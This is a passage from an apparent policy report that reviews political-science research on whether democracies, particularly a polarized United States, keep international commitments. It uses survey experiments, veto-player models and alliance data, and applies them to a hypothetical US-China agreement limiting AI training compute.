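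Suppose cooperation is worth 3 a year to the citizens, and a leader who has just cheated would otherwise stay for four more years. The citizens would lose 12 by keeping that leader. They will vote the leader out if they would lose only 2 by holding an election, but they will put up with the leader if the only alternative is an uprising in which they would lose 20. A leader who can be voted out knows that cheating means losing office, so other governments can trust that leader with larger commitments than one who can be removed only by an uprising.

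The theory avoids Slantchev's objection that citizens may gain nothing by punishing a leader after the fact, because here they gain even if they see nothing wrong with breaking promises. It also gives a more hopeful account of elections than the earlier example, in which a successor inherits only part of the penalty. If foreign governments stop cooperating with any leader who breaks the agreement, a successor who never signed it has as much to lose as the president who did.

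Whether voters would remove a leader for breaking an agreement depends on how much they value the cooperation it brings. They may value it so little that losing it does not affect their votes, particularly if the benefits go to a few companies. A candidate who wins after promising to leave an agreement can reasonably conclude that voters will not miss it. Like audience costs, the threat of removal also matters little to a president in a second term.

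The foreign government must also be able to stop cooperating and later start again, which is easy to imagine with tariffs or aid. If the United States broke a compute deal, China could stop limiting its AI training until the next president took office, but by then it might be unwilling to accept the old limit again. In that case, the punishment would still hurt American voters, but removing the president would not restore what they had lost.

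### Shifting majorities and organized interests

Elections are also the basis of the case against democratic reliability. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) argue that regular changes of government make a democracy's informal commitments less dependable, because a new government has reason to direct benefits to different people. An alliance or trade concession that suited the last government's supporters may do little for the new government's supporters.

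Policy can become unstable even if no one changes their mind. In a standard example from voting theory, three equally large groups of voters rank three options for an existing agreement as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Keep it | Renegotiate it | End it |
| Group B | Renegotiate it | End it | Keep it |
| Group C | End it | Keep it | Renegotiate it |

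Groups B and C would rather end the agreement than keep it, so a candidate can win by promising to end it. Once it has ended, A and B would prefer a renegotiated agreement to none. If they get one, A and C would prefer the original. A majority always favors some change, and the outcome depends on which choice politicians put to voters. Real preferences may not form a cycle like this, but if they do, there is no stable answer to whether "the public" supports an agreement. Veto players would slow these changes, since each one would need the consent of people who lose from it.

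Gartzke and Gleditsch also point to the effort of following politics and the advantages of organized groups. Suppose that breaking a trade promise would cost each of 100 million people one dollar and earn a single industry 50 million dollars. The public would lose twice what the industry gained, but few people will study trade policy to save a dollar, while the industry can afford lobbyists. A government that responds to the people who lobby it may break the promise, and the voters who were supposed to punish it may never find out.

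Lobbying can also protect a promise. American chipmakers that had built up sales in China would have good reason to defend an agreement that allowed those sales, and they would be easier to organize than the general public. The argument about interest groups therefore does not show that democracies are unreliable in general. It suggests that the reliability of a particular promise depends partly on whether the people who gain from it are well organized and will still be when it comes due.

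Gartzke and Gleditsch also dispute other scholars' view that findings like Gaubatz's on long-lasting alliances show democracies to be better allies. They argue that governments sign formal alliances to make their promises more believable, and that democracies may gain the most from signing because their informal promises are the least believable. Long alliances would then show how much democracies need formal agreements rather than how reliably they act. Gartzke and Gleditsch's own test, which looked at whether states intervened to help their allies, suggested that democracies were less reliable.

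If this is right, the legal form of a compute deal would matter more for the United States than for a country with fewer changes of government. A political commitment would be exposed to the turnover and lobbying that Gartzke and Gleditsch describe.

### Polarization and presidents who act alone

In *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), Kenneth Schultz attributes much of the growing concern about American promises to polarization, meaning the parties' growing disagreement over policy, their growing dislike of each other, or both. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, summarizes his argument as being that policy swings sharply when a new party takes office, which makes commitments to both allies and adversaries more difficult. Turnover alone cannot explain why the concern has grown, because governments have always changed hands.

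The veto-player example complicates this. Polarization might spread the three players from 2, 4 and 6 to 0, 4 and 10. At least one of them would then block any change to an existing law, so an agreement already written into law should be safer than before. But they would rarely agree to write a new one. Burns (2020), in *Polarized Politics Has Infected American Diplomacy*, recalls the Senate's 2012 vote on a disability treaty modeled on US law. Bob Dole, a wounded veteran and former Republican leader of the Senate, came in a wheelchair to ask for support, but most Republican senators voted no.

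A president who cannot get the Senate's consent can still make an executive agreement or a political commitment, but the next president, acting alone, can often undo it. Suppose one party's presidents want a policy at 3 on some scale and the other's want it at 6. If each president sets the policy alone, it moves by 3 points whenever the White House passes to the other party. If the parties drift to 1 and 9, it moves by 8. Walt (2019), in *America’s Polarization Is a Foreign Policy Problem, Too*, thinks the swings may be worse than Schultz suggests, because each party has reason to pursue its most extreme projects while it has the chance.

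Foreign governments can foresee that a new administration may abandon an agreement. During the nuclear talks with Iran, an Iranian diplomat asked Burns, then an American negotiator, why another administration would not do so. Burns assured him that the American system would uphold the agreement, which proved wrong. A government that doubts an agreement will last may refuse to sign, but it may also ask for more in advance or offer only concessions that it can quickly reverse. Polarization could therefore change the terms of agreements well before it ends any of them.

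*Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Democracies are supposed to have three advantages in foreign affairs: stable policies, credible signals to adversaries and reliable commitments to allies. All three depend on voters being able to remove a leader, and on other parts of the government, such as the legislature, the opposition and the courts, being able to obstruct one. Myrick argues that extreme polarization, in which policy disagreement and mutual dislike feed each other, weakens both constraints.

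Voters become weaker judges because they look first at the president's party. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2026) describes a survey experiment, run before the 2024 election, in which 4,000 Americans read about imagined crises with an adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half imagined Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a response by their own party's president and disapprove of the same response by the other party's. Approving of how a president handles a crisis differs from forgiving a broken promise, but a president who expects such loyalty has less to fear from breaking one.

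Polarized voters may also care less about how the country enters and leaves agreements than about getting the policy they want. Politicians can then benefit from campaigning against the other party's foreign policy achievements. In the Democracy Works podcast interview *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026), Myrick contrasts this with an older "tacit partisan truce", under which each party accepted some of the other's commitments because both knew they would eventually lose power. The situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the two parties. If one party expects the other to abandon its agreements anyway, it gains little by respecting the other's.

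Congress also becomes a weaker check, because legislators from the president's party rarely want to side with the opposition, and the opposition seldom has enough votes to act alone. After American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January 2026, the objections in Congress came largely from Democrats. Presidents can so make and break commitments with less interference, and Myrick expects them to do so when it benefits them or their party. A successor can then more easily abandon the agreements they made without the other party's support.

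Polarization also undermines a tactic that once helped democratic negotiators. A president could get better terms by telling a foreign government that Congress would never ratify the current ones. This works if the opposition in Congress would accept a good enough deal. If it will reject anything the president negotiates, the foreign government has no reason to concede more to win it over.

This reasoning is plausible, but some steps are weaker than others. Presidents had turned to executive agreements long before the recent rise in polarization, so convenience and the growing amount of diplomatic business must explain part of the trend. Friedrichs and Tama (2022), in *Polarization and US foreign policy*, review research in which polarization weakens Congress and expands presidential power, but they also report that Democrats and Republicans still vote together surprisingly often on foreign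 policy. Congress has kept some influence by attaching limits to spending bills. Opponents of a compute deal could use such a limit to deny money for inspections, even if they lacked the votes to end the deal.

Polarization also varies by issue. Myrick notes that foreign policy divides the parties less in the United States than in South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, and that both American parties still broadly support sanctions on adversaries and investment in technological competition. Myrick doubts, however, that a crisis with China would unite the parties under the current administration. Even if it did, their agreement might not help a compute deal. A shared wish to stay ahead of China would make American policy steadier from one president to the next, but it would be more likely to preserve export controls than to preserve a promise to relax them.

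## Survey experiments on whether voters punish broken promises

Audience costs are hard to find in the historical record because leaders who fear them may avoid commitments they might have to break. Survey experiments avoid this problem by using hypothetical commitments. Researchers write a short scenario in which a president faces a foreign crisis, vary what the president says or does, and show each respondent one version at random. They then compare how many people in each group approve of how the president handled the crisis.

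### Measuring the cost of an empty threat

Most of these studies follow the design of *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), by the political scientist Michael Tomz. American respondents read about a country that invades its neighbor. In one version the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another the president threatens to send troops if the attack continues, then sends none when it does. No American troops go in either version, so respondents who simply dislike that outcome have equal reason to disapprove of both presidents. The audience cost is the gap in approval:

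$$\text{audience cost} = \text{approval}_{\text{stayed out as announced}} - \text{approval}_{\text{threatened, then backed out}}$$

Real cases such as the Iran hostage crisis rarely allow this comparison.

Tomz also varied the circumstances of the invasion and how far the president went before backing down, from words to a limited use of force. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that backing down reduced support for the president in Tomz's experiment by 16 percentage points. Of those who explained their disapproval, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another. Respondents mostly worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority objected to the dishonesty itself.

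Levy and colleagues repeated the core of the experiment in 2014 with 2,226 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of those told that the president stayed out as announced, 51% approved of him, compared with 29% of those told that he threatened to act and backed out. The 95% confidence interval for this 22-point difference runs from 16 to 30, so the result is compatible with Tomz's. The sample was much younger than the American public and had more college graduates, but the results were similar across the subgroups they checked.

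The finding also holds outside the United States. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) ran four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. All four generalized well. In Brazil, for example, backing down lowered approval by 0.87 points on the study's scale (standard error 0.08, 2,004 respondents), according to the supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

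Bassan-Nygate and colleagues tested whether effects had the same direction in each country, not whether they were the same size. All seven countries are democracies, so the study can't show whether people in autocracies mind empty threats less. If they mind just as much, any democratic advantage must come from citizens' ability to act on their disapproval.

An audience cost makes a threat credible only if voters would not punish the leader even more for carrying it out. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. They ran two large experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. The figures from Levy and colleagues, which show the percentage of respondents who approved of the president in each case, allow a simple version of the comparison.

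| | United States stays out | United States sends troops |
|---|---|---|
| President had threatened to intervene | 29% | 53% |
| President had promised to stay out | 51% | 41% |

After a threat, sending troops was 24 points more popular than staying out, but after a promise to stay out it was 10 points less popular. Voters' preferred course therefore depended on what the president had said earlier, much as Fearon's theory requires. But the story left out casualties and whether the intervention succeeded, and heavy casualties would probably make sending troops less popular in both cases.

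### Broken promises of restraint and broken trade agreements

What the United States would offer in a compute deal is more like a promise to stay out of a war than a threat to enter one. The president who broke that promise had 41% approval, compared with 53% for the president who threatened to send troops and did so. This 12-point penalty (confidence interval 4 to 19) was roughly half the penalty for an empty threat.

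Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", in which case sending troops later would not clearly break the promise. A written agreement with definite terms would leave less room for that reading, and voters might punish a breach more. The president in the story was also announcing a policy, partly for an American audience, and no foreign government had given anything up in return. Voters might be angrier at a president who cheated a partner, or they might care less if the partner was a rival.

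Trade agreements are real bargains, but the evidence on them gives less support to the theory that voters punish broken promises. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, separated respondents by whether they supported free trade, opposed it or had no opinion. Supporters and opponents reacted little to learning that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Only those with no opinion changed their view of the leader.

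The two groups with firm views may have reacted so little for different reasons. Opponents of free trade got a policy they wanted. Supporters would have disapproved of new trade barriers even without an agreement, so breaking one may have added little to their disapproval. If so, neither group would have given the foreign partner much extra protection because of the promise.

An invented example shows how firm opinions can dilute an audience cost. Suppose 40% of voters support free trade, 40% oppose it and 20% have no opinion. If breaking an agreement lowers approval by 20 points among those with no opinion and has no effect on anyone else, the average cost is

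$$0.2 \times 20 = 4 \text{ points}$$

Many Americans may have no settled view on chip exports, so on this reasoning a broken compute deal could produce a larger reaction than a broken trade agreement. But people without an opinion on a subject are also less likely to follow news about it. In a survey, the researcher tells them about the breach, whereas in practice they may hear about it late or not at all.

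Foreign governments can try to make sure voters hear about a broken promise. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, studied the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on social pressure for enforcement. In experiments with national samples of Americans, criticism from foreign countries increased public support for honoring the agreement. This is some evidence that people respond to a promise even when the subject is politically contentious. But people who support complying with an agreement may not be ready to vote against a president who leaves it.

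### How a good excuse reduces the cost

In the basic experiments, the president backs out without giving a reason, which real presidents seldom do. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) had the president explain that new information had changed the situation. Approval was 39% for a president who made a threat and then backed down with this explanation, and 33% for one who never got involved. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a penalty for the empty threat.

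Levy and colleagues found an even larger effect. When the president cited new information, approval for backing out of a threat to send troops rose from 29% to 65%, 14 points higher than for staying out from the start. Respondents seem to have rewarded the president for changing course sensibly. When the president had promised to stay out but then sent troops, the same kind of explanation raised approval from 41% to 51%. That is about the level for a president who had threatened to send troops and did, so the explanation removed the penalty for breaking the promise but didn't earn the president extra approval.

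The improvement may be smaller partly because respondents had already assumed an excuse. Among people who read no explanation, those whose president broke the promise to stay out were 8 points more likely than those whose president abandoned a threat to assume that new information lay behind the decision. If so, the 12-point penalty would have been larger without that assumption. *Backing Out Or Backing In?* treats this as only part of the explanation for the difference between threats and promises.

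The explanation in these stories was unusually strong because respondents read both that the president had received new intelligence and that military experts agreed with the change of course. When Levy and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up survey, each reduced the penalty by itself, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more. Nobody in the stories challenged the president's account, whereas in a real dispute the opposition might say that the intelligence was wrong or that the president had planned to leave all along.

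A weaker justification can also reduce the punishment. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf 2019) found that respondents punished presidents less for backing down if the president said it was in America's interest, which almost any president could say about almost any decision.

If China secretly exceeded its limit on AI training, most people would think the United States had a legitimate excuse to stop supplying chips, and a sensible agreement would provide for this. The danger for China is that American voters could not easily tell a true accusation from a false one, particularly if the evidence was secret. A president who wanted to leave the agreement for other reasons could make the same accusation and might escape most of the voters' punishment.

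In the experiments behind the 16- and 22-point estimates, researchers assign the breach at random and give the president no defense. Real presidents choose when to break a commitment and can wait until they have a persuasive explanation, so voters probably punish actual breaches less, on average, than these estimates suggest.

### Party loyalty

The evidence is less clear on whether voters excuse their own party's president. Evers and colleagues compared Donald Trump with Barack Obama and found that supporters of both parties punished either president for making threats and backing down. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (Bäcker-Peral and Park 2023) cites earlier experiments with similar results, including one in which alliance treaties raised audience costs among supporters of both parties. But in Myrick's experiment with imagined crises under Harris or Trump, people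 favored their own party's president, and strong partisans did so more.

These results can be reconciled. Suppose 80% of a president's own party and 30% of the other party approve when the president keeps a commitment, and breaking it lowers approval by 16 points in each group, to 64% and 14%. The audience cost is the same in both parties, as Evers and colleagues found, yet approval still differs by 50 points between them, as Myrick's results suggest it would. Keeping the approval of 64% of the party might be enough to survive a primary, although losing 16 points among loyal supporters could still lead to defeat in a close general election.

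The 2026 war with Iran is a rough real-world test of party loyalty. Trump had campaigned on an "America First" agenda, which Myrick thinks fits poorly with military intervention in the Middle East. A large majority of Republicans still supported the war, while a large majority of Democrats opposed it. But a campaign theme is much vaguer than a signed agreement, and many Republicans may not have seen any contradiction.

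Leaders may also change whether voters want a promise kept. Bäcker-Peral and Park studied this using the American commitment to defend South Korea. They ran online surveys of 1,896 people in 2021–22 and 625 in 2023, in which respondents rated their support for American action from −5 to +5.

In one experiment, respondents saw a made-up news report in which Trump, Joe Biden or a fictitious expert promised to do everything possible to defend South Korea. Republicans supported defending South Korea about 1.1 points more when the promise came from Trump than when it came from the expert, while Biden made no difference to them. Democrats were about 0.4 points more supportive when the speaker was Biden and 0.3 points less supportive when it was Trump, although the evidence for the drop was weak. Trump's effect on Republicans is striking because he had often criticized the alliance while in office.

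Another experiment tested how hostile messages affect support for sending more troops to South Korea. Respondents read either no message or an invented social media post against the idea. Even posts with fairly mild wording, such as a complaint that South Korea was "relying excessively on U.S. support", reduced Republican support by about a point. Posts with the phrase "ripping us off" reduced it by roughly another half point. Support among Democrats changed much less, and none of the effects on them was statistically significant.

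Posts that appealed to American values or to a duty toward international partners had no significant effect on either party. A politician who wants to end an agreement may therefore have an easier task than one who wants to defend it. But the comparison was not quite even, since the harshest messages used Trump's own language and the favorable ones were not closely associated with any leader. The experiments also measured support for helping an ally, not whether voters would punish a president who refused. Voters would start with less goodwill toward China, so critics might turn them against a compute deal even more easily.

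### From disapproval to losing office

A fall in approval deters a president only if it threatens something the president values, such as reelection. The experiments describe one issue in isolation and make sure every respondent knows what happened, while voters in an election have other concerns and may have missed the news. Suppose half of voters hear about a broken agreement, approval falls by 16 points among them, and one in four of those who withdraw their approval also withdraws their vote. The president loses

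$$0.5 \times 16 \times 0.25 = 2 \text{ points}$$

of the vote. That could decide a close election. If only one in twenty withdraws their vote, the loss is 0.4 points, which would rarely matter. The experiments provide evidence for the 16 points but not for the other two numbers, so they are compatible with audience costs that are politically serious or almost negligible.

Respondents also give their opinion immediately after reading the story. If a president who took office in January 2029 left an agreement that spring, voters could not respond in a presidential election for more than three years. Some might remember the decision, especially if it had visible consequences such as a trade war. Others would have forgotten it or come to regard it as normal. An experiment that measures approval once, on the same day, cannot show whether disapproval would last until the election.

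The largest gap in the evidence concerns successors. In Tomz's experiment, and in the studies that follow it closely, the same president makes the commitment and breaks it. A compute deal signed before the 2028 election could instead pass to a president who had campaigned against it. Most of Tomz's respondents who criticized the empty threat objected that the president had said one thing and done another, and that objection would not apply to a successor who had opposed the deal from the start.

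Some of the penalty could still carry over to a president's successor. Levy and colleagues asked respondents whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in the future, and found that doubts about this explained more of the punishment than doubts about the president's competence. Voters could have the same doubts if a successor broke the promise. The 1953 alliance with South Korea offers a limited test of an inherited commitment. Bäcker-Peral and Park told some respondents about the treaty and found little evidence that this affected their support for defending South Korea, though many probably already knew about the alliance.

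How much of the penalty carries over to an elected successor matters a great deal, as the earlier numerical example showed. A direct test would have one group read about a president who breaks their own agreement and another about a president who ends a predecessor's agreement after campaigning against it. Each group would need a comparison group that reads about a president adopting the same policy when no agreement exists.

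## Survey experiments on how foreigners judge democratic promises

Even if voters would punish a president for breaking an agreement, that threat reassures another government only if that government believes in it. Some researchers have therefore run experiments that ask respondents how they expect a foreign country with a given kind of politics to behave.

### Whether observers expect democracies to stand firm

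If Fearon's theory is right and observers understand it, they should expect a democracy to back down less often than an otherwise similar autocracy. Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021) with a conjoint experiment, which varies many features at once. Respondents compared two invented countries in a dispute and judged which was more likely to stand firm. The researchers randomly assigned each country's features, including its type of government, military strength, stake in the dispute and past behavior. Democracies were therefore as likely as autocracies to be strong or to have a lot at stake, so any average difference in how respondents judged them came from the type of government.

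The main sample of ordinary Americans rated democracies as less resolved than autocracies, and so did a separate group of elite decision-makers. The two groups also interpreted costly signals in similar ways, so both seem to have accepted that a country can demonstrate resolve through its actions.

This is a problem for the theory even if audience costs are real. If the opponent thinks democracies are soft, a democratic leader would still face punishment for backing down but would get no bargaining advantage from that risk.

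The experiment measured resolve in a dispute, though, and a compute deal would depend on restraint. Looking irresolute might make it easier for a country to convince others that it will leave them alone, just as strength can make a state's assurances less believable, but Kertzer and his co-authors did not test this.

### British views of a polarized United States

Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, asked about promises more directly in a survey experiment with about 2,000 British adults. It ran in October 2018, five months after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran. The experiment tests one part of Myrick's wider theory that polarization weakens the foreign policy advantages of democracies.

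One group went straight to the questions. Another first read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, with examples such as abortion, gun laws and taxes. A third read that supporters of the two parties increasingly dislike each other and that, for instance, more of them would oppose their child marrying someone from the other party. Everyone then rated six statements from 1 to 7. In the table, higher numbers are always more favorable to the United States, and an asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

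| View of the United States | Average with no text | Change after reading about policy disagreement | Change after reading about mutual dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would come to Britain's aid | 4.75 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Still keeps its commitments | 3.24 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Britain should join it in future agreements | 4.33 | −0.18* | −0.03 |
| Will be a reliable future partner | 3.85 | −0.22* | −0.08 |
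| Does what is right in international politics | 3.29 | −0.20* | −0.08 |
| Britain should look to it for leadership | 3.10 | −0.17 | +0.01 |

Myrick concludes that polarization does more harm to a country's prospects for new agreements than to trust in its existing ones. This makes sense because a new agreement takes effort and concessions, which are wasted if the next president withdraws from it. The effects are small, but the treatment was only a few sentences about American politics, none of them about foreign policy. It made respondents 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable partner.

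The contrast between old and new commitments is weaker than it first appears. Confidence that the United States would come to Britain's aid fell by 0.13, not much less than the 0.18 fall in willingness to join future agreements, although only the second is statistically significant. Belief that the United States keeps its commitments hardly changed. Its low starting point may partly explain this, but not fully, because the two views about American leadership started about as low and still fell.

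Myrick also concludes that policy disagreement matters more than mutual dislike. The pattern in the table fits this conclusion, since none of the changes in the last column is significant. But comparing the two texts directly gives weaker evidence. Their effects on future reliability differ by about 0.14, and if the two groups were of similar size, the standard error of that difference is about 0.10, so the gap could easily have arisen by chance. If the finding holds, and holds in Beijing too, Chinese officials would worry more about how far apart the American parties are on chip exports than about how much American voters dislike each other.

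Myrick also ran a version of the experiment with 150 members of Parliament. In *Featured Graduate Student Research*, a short account of the project, Myrick reports that those who had read about polarization were 10 percentage points more likely to be uncertain what American foreign policy would look like in a decade. Surveys rarely reach so many serving politicians, and the MPs' answers fit those of the public. But if half of the MPs read the text, the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points either way, so their result means little by itself.

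### A hypothetical American government in 2028

Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad*, tested the separate effects of several kinds of political division that tend to occur together. In August 2024 they surveyed about 6,000 people in Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States (their draft gives 6,009 in the text and 6,099 in the tables). They asked respondents to imagine the American government of 2028 and randomly varied the president's party, whether the president was moderate or "very partisan", which party controlled Congress, and whether the public was highly polarized.

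The table shows, in percentage points, how much each kind of division changed the share of respondents who answered favorably. For Americans, the question about a promise of nuclear protection concerned US allies.

| | Favorable view of the US government | Promise to protect respondent's country is reliable | Likely to prevent a nuclear attack on NATO | Likely to prevent a nuclear attack on the US |
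|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 | −5.3 | −2.8 | −3.1 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Divided government | −8.7 | −4.0 | −1.8 | −1.7 |

The first column, on how much respondents disliked a divided America, shows the largest effects but is probably the least relevant to credibility. Part of that dislike may come from the wording, since respondents read that the very partisan president held "extreme" beliefs. The effects are less than half as large for the question about whether the promise is reliable, which is closest to what a partner in an agreement would want to know.

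The effects below 2 points could be noise. Webley-Brown and Sukin calculate their standard errors by grouping respondents by country, which often understates uncertainty when there are only five groups. A simple comparison of two halves of a sample this size gives a standard error of roughly one point, and by that standard the effects of 4 and 5 points are secure.

The result for divided government seems to contradict the idea that veto players make promises more believable. Respondents who explained their answers mostly feared slow decisions or paralysis in a crisis. That fear makes sense for nuclear protection, where the United States has to act quickly to keep its word. Paralysis would matter less for a promise already written into law than for one that depended on regularly issuing export licenses.

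Respondents worried about polarization for a reason closer to the concerns about a compute deal. One wrote that polarization could make allies "worry about future shifts in leadership or partisan reversals". Webley-Brown and Sukin repeated the study in June 2025, after Trump had replaced Biden, with 1,590 people in the United States and Britain, and got broadly similar results.

The president's party, by contrast, made little difference in the main study. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* (2026), a notice of the published article, also stresses that polarization undermines trust whichever party governs. The article appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* with a slightly different abstract from the draft's. Webley-Brown and Sukin now refer to "presidential ideology" instead of partisanship, which better describes a president with extreme beliefs, and they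 call polarization the most important of the political conditions they tested.

Foreigners may still care who is president, because a party label on an imaginary leader carries much less information than a real leader's record. In the Institute for Global Affairs' *Ruptures and New Realities* (2025), only 28% of Western Europeans thought the United States would be at least a somewhat reliable guarantor of European security over the next decade. The figure had been 25 points higher a year earlier, before Trump returned to office. That drop is nearly five times the largest effect on reliability in the 2028 experiment. A poll can't isolate the cause, and much else happened that year, but the drop suggests that what a government says and does can change foreign beliefs faster than a general awareness of American divisions does.

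### Evidence from China

Most of these respondents live in countries that depend on American protection or cooperate closely with Washington, and some are Americans. A compute deal would need to convince Chinese officials, who would be judging a rival rather than an ally. Myrick regards Britain as a hard test because British attitudes toward the United States are well established, and expects polarization to do more damage where relations are weaker. The available evidence from China doesn't support this expectation, although it concerns a different question.

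*Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (Myrick and Wang 2024) tests whether polarization emboldens America's adversaries, as many American officials say it does. In March 2022, Myrick and Wang surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China. Half read four illustrated screens of text about American polarization, adapted from articles in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The text covered policy disagreement, mutual hostility and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. All respondents then said how assertive China should be toward the United States in the next few years.

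The two groups gave almost identical answers on average. With about a thousand people in each, a large effect would probably have shown up. The text also didn't make respondents want a tougher line on Taiwan or the South China Sea, which they saw as mattering more to China than to the United States. Those who read the text had understood it, since they were less likely than the other group to say that the two American parties agree, but they didn't think what it described would change much abroad.

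The most useful result for a compute deal is a secondary finding by Myrick and Wang that reading about polarization did not make respondents less confident in their forecasts of American policy. Myrick and Wang had reasoned that polarization might make that policy look unpredictable. Average confidence was between 75 and 80 out of 100, and the typical respondent expected American foreign policy to stay about the same.

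This is less encouraging than it could sound, because in 2022 a stable American policy toward China meant continued rivalry. People can be confident that a rival will stay hostile without believing it would honor a bargain, and the survey had no question about one. It also took place seven months before the first broad US controls on AI chips. Its respondents were more urban, educated and politically engaged than the Chinese population, which makes them somewhat more like officials but not a substitute for them.

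Myrick and Wang also examined what governments did. They compared how the foreign ministries and militaries of eight US rivals (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, Syria and Venezuela) treated the United States and other countries before and after January 6. The rivals became slightly more hostile to the United States for about ten days, mainly by criticizing and mocking it. The difference then faded, and by fifty days the rivals were, if anything, a little more cooperative.

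So there is little sign that polarization emboldened these governments in the short run. But a government that has lost faith in American promises may instead decline to sign an agreement, or offer less, and neither study could detect that. Myrick and Wang think polarization can make agreements with adversaries harder to reach. They add that Chinese leaders might form different expectations for each American party if the parties came to disagree more about China.

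General hostility to the United States would not necessarily rule out a deal. Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* finds that pessimism about cooperation and dislike of the other country are related but distinct. The surveys suggest that the Chinese public is cautiously optimistic about diplomacy even though it expects more rivalry. This resembles the gap between dislike and distrust in the 2028 experiment.

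How far these findings apply to officials is uncertain. Myrick cites research by Kertzer which found that much of the difference between elite and public opinion reflects differences in characteristics such as age and education, not expertise. Myrick and Wang warn, however, that Chinese elites and the Chinese public differ considerably on various policy issues. Kertzer and co-authors also point out in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025) that leaders usually rely on advisers when judging a rival's intentions, whereas most survey respondents answer alone.

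Some evidence suggests that officials consider another country's domestic politics when they judge its credibility. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Sukin and colleagues ran experiments with British members of Parliament and with British and American government employees. All three groups found an Indian threat to use nuclear weapons against Pakistan more believable when public opinion supported it. If Chinese officials reason the same way, they would look for signs that American voters support a compute deal. But these experiments again tested a threat rather than a promise, and the participants worked for democracies.

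Myrick and Wang quote several Chinese scholars and analysts who disagree about American polarization. A political scientist at Tsinghua University called it "still a periodic phenomenon", not a sign of inevitable decline. A scholar at Peking University warned against underestimating how well the United States can unite and mobilize. Both were writing about American power rather than whether Americans keep their word. If the United States recovered its unity, it might become a steadier partner or a more determined rival.

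Other analysts in Beijing blame extreme polarization in the United States for what they call the "vilification of China." If American politicians attack China to win votes, a president would have a reason to abandon a compute deal even while China was complying with it, and the temptation would be greatest around an election.

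## Statistical studies of threats and alliances

Historical records of disputes and alliances go back two centuries and show what governments did, while surveys show how people say they would react to a broken promise. Researchers have used these records to test whether opponents give way more readily to democracies and whether democracies make better allies. The results conflict, partly because the studies define success differently.

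### Threats

The early tests favored Fearon. In *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (1999), Kenneth Schultz found that states were less likely to respond to a military challenge with military action if the challenger was a democracy. Higher audience costs would produce this result, but as Weeks points out, Schultz explained it differently. He argued that because parties in a democracy compete in public, a foreign government can see whether the opposition supports a threat, and has more reason to take the threat seriously if the opposition does.

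Tests of this kind usually compared democracies with all other states as a single group. When Weeks separated autocracies by type, democracies no longer had an advantage over most of them, because a few types with little credibility, such as personalist dictatorships, had lowered the average for the whole group.

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the datasets most often used for these tests contain few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. The standard list of military disputes includes any case in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, even if it demanded nothing. If a navy seizes a foreign fishing boat and the other government only protests, the case can be listed as a dispute with no military response, which makes the seizure look like a successful threat. A government that mobilizes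 its army but then concedes everything appears in the data to have resisted.

Downes and Sechser therefore turned to a new dataset, Militarized Compellent Threats, which covers cases in which one state demanded that another change its behavior and threatened to use force if it refused. Because each case included an actual demand, they could check whether the target complied. Threats from democracies were no more successful than threats from other states.

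A threat can fail even if the target believes it, because the demand is too large or because the target expects to suffer whatever it does, as Saddam Hussein did in the 1990s. So the result doesn't prove that democracies lack credibility, but it does remove much of the statistical support for the idea that they are more credible in a crisis. Alliances are closer to a compute deal than threats are, because the members write down in advance what they will do for each other.

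### Three ways to judge an ally

Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies last longest. Studies like this estimate the chance that an alliance still in force will end in the coming year. Small differences in that chance add up, so half of all alliances will be gone after about eight years if it is 8% every year, but after about seventeen if it is 4%. The finding does not show what the members would do in a war.

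Earlier research on wars suggested that allies joined the fighting only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found this hard to reconcile with theories of why governments form alliances, and they looked again at what the treaties required. Many applied only in particular circumstances. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, give the example of the Southeast Asian defense treaty of 1954, in which the United States limited its military obligation to "communist aggression". It could therefore stay out when Pakistan, another member, went to war with India in 1965. A researcher who only checked whether allies joined the war would count this as a broken commitment.

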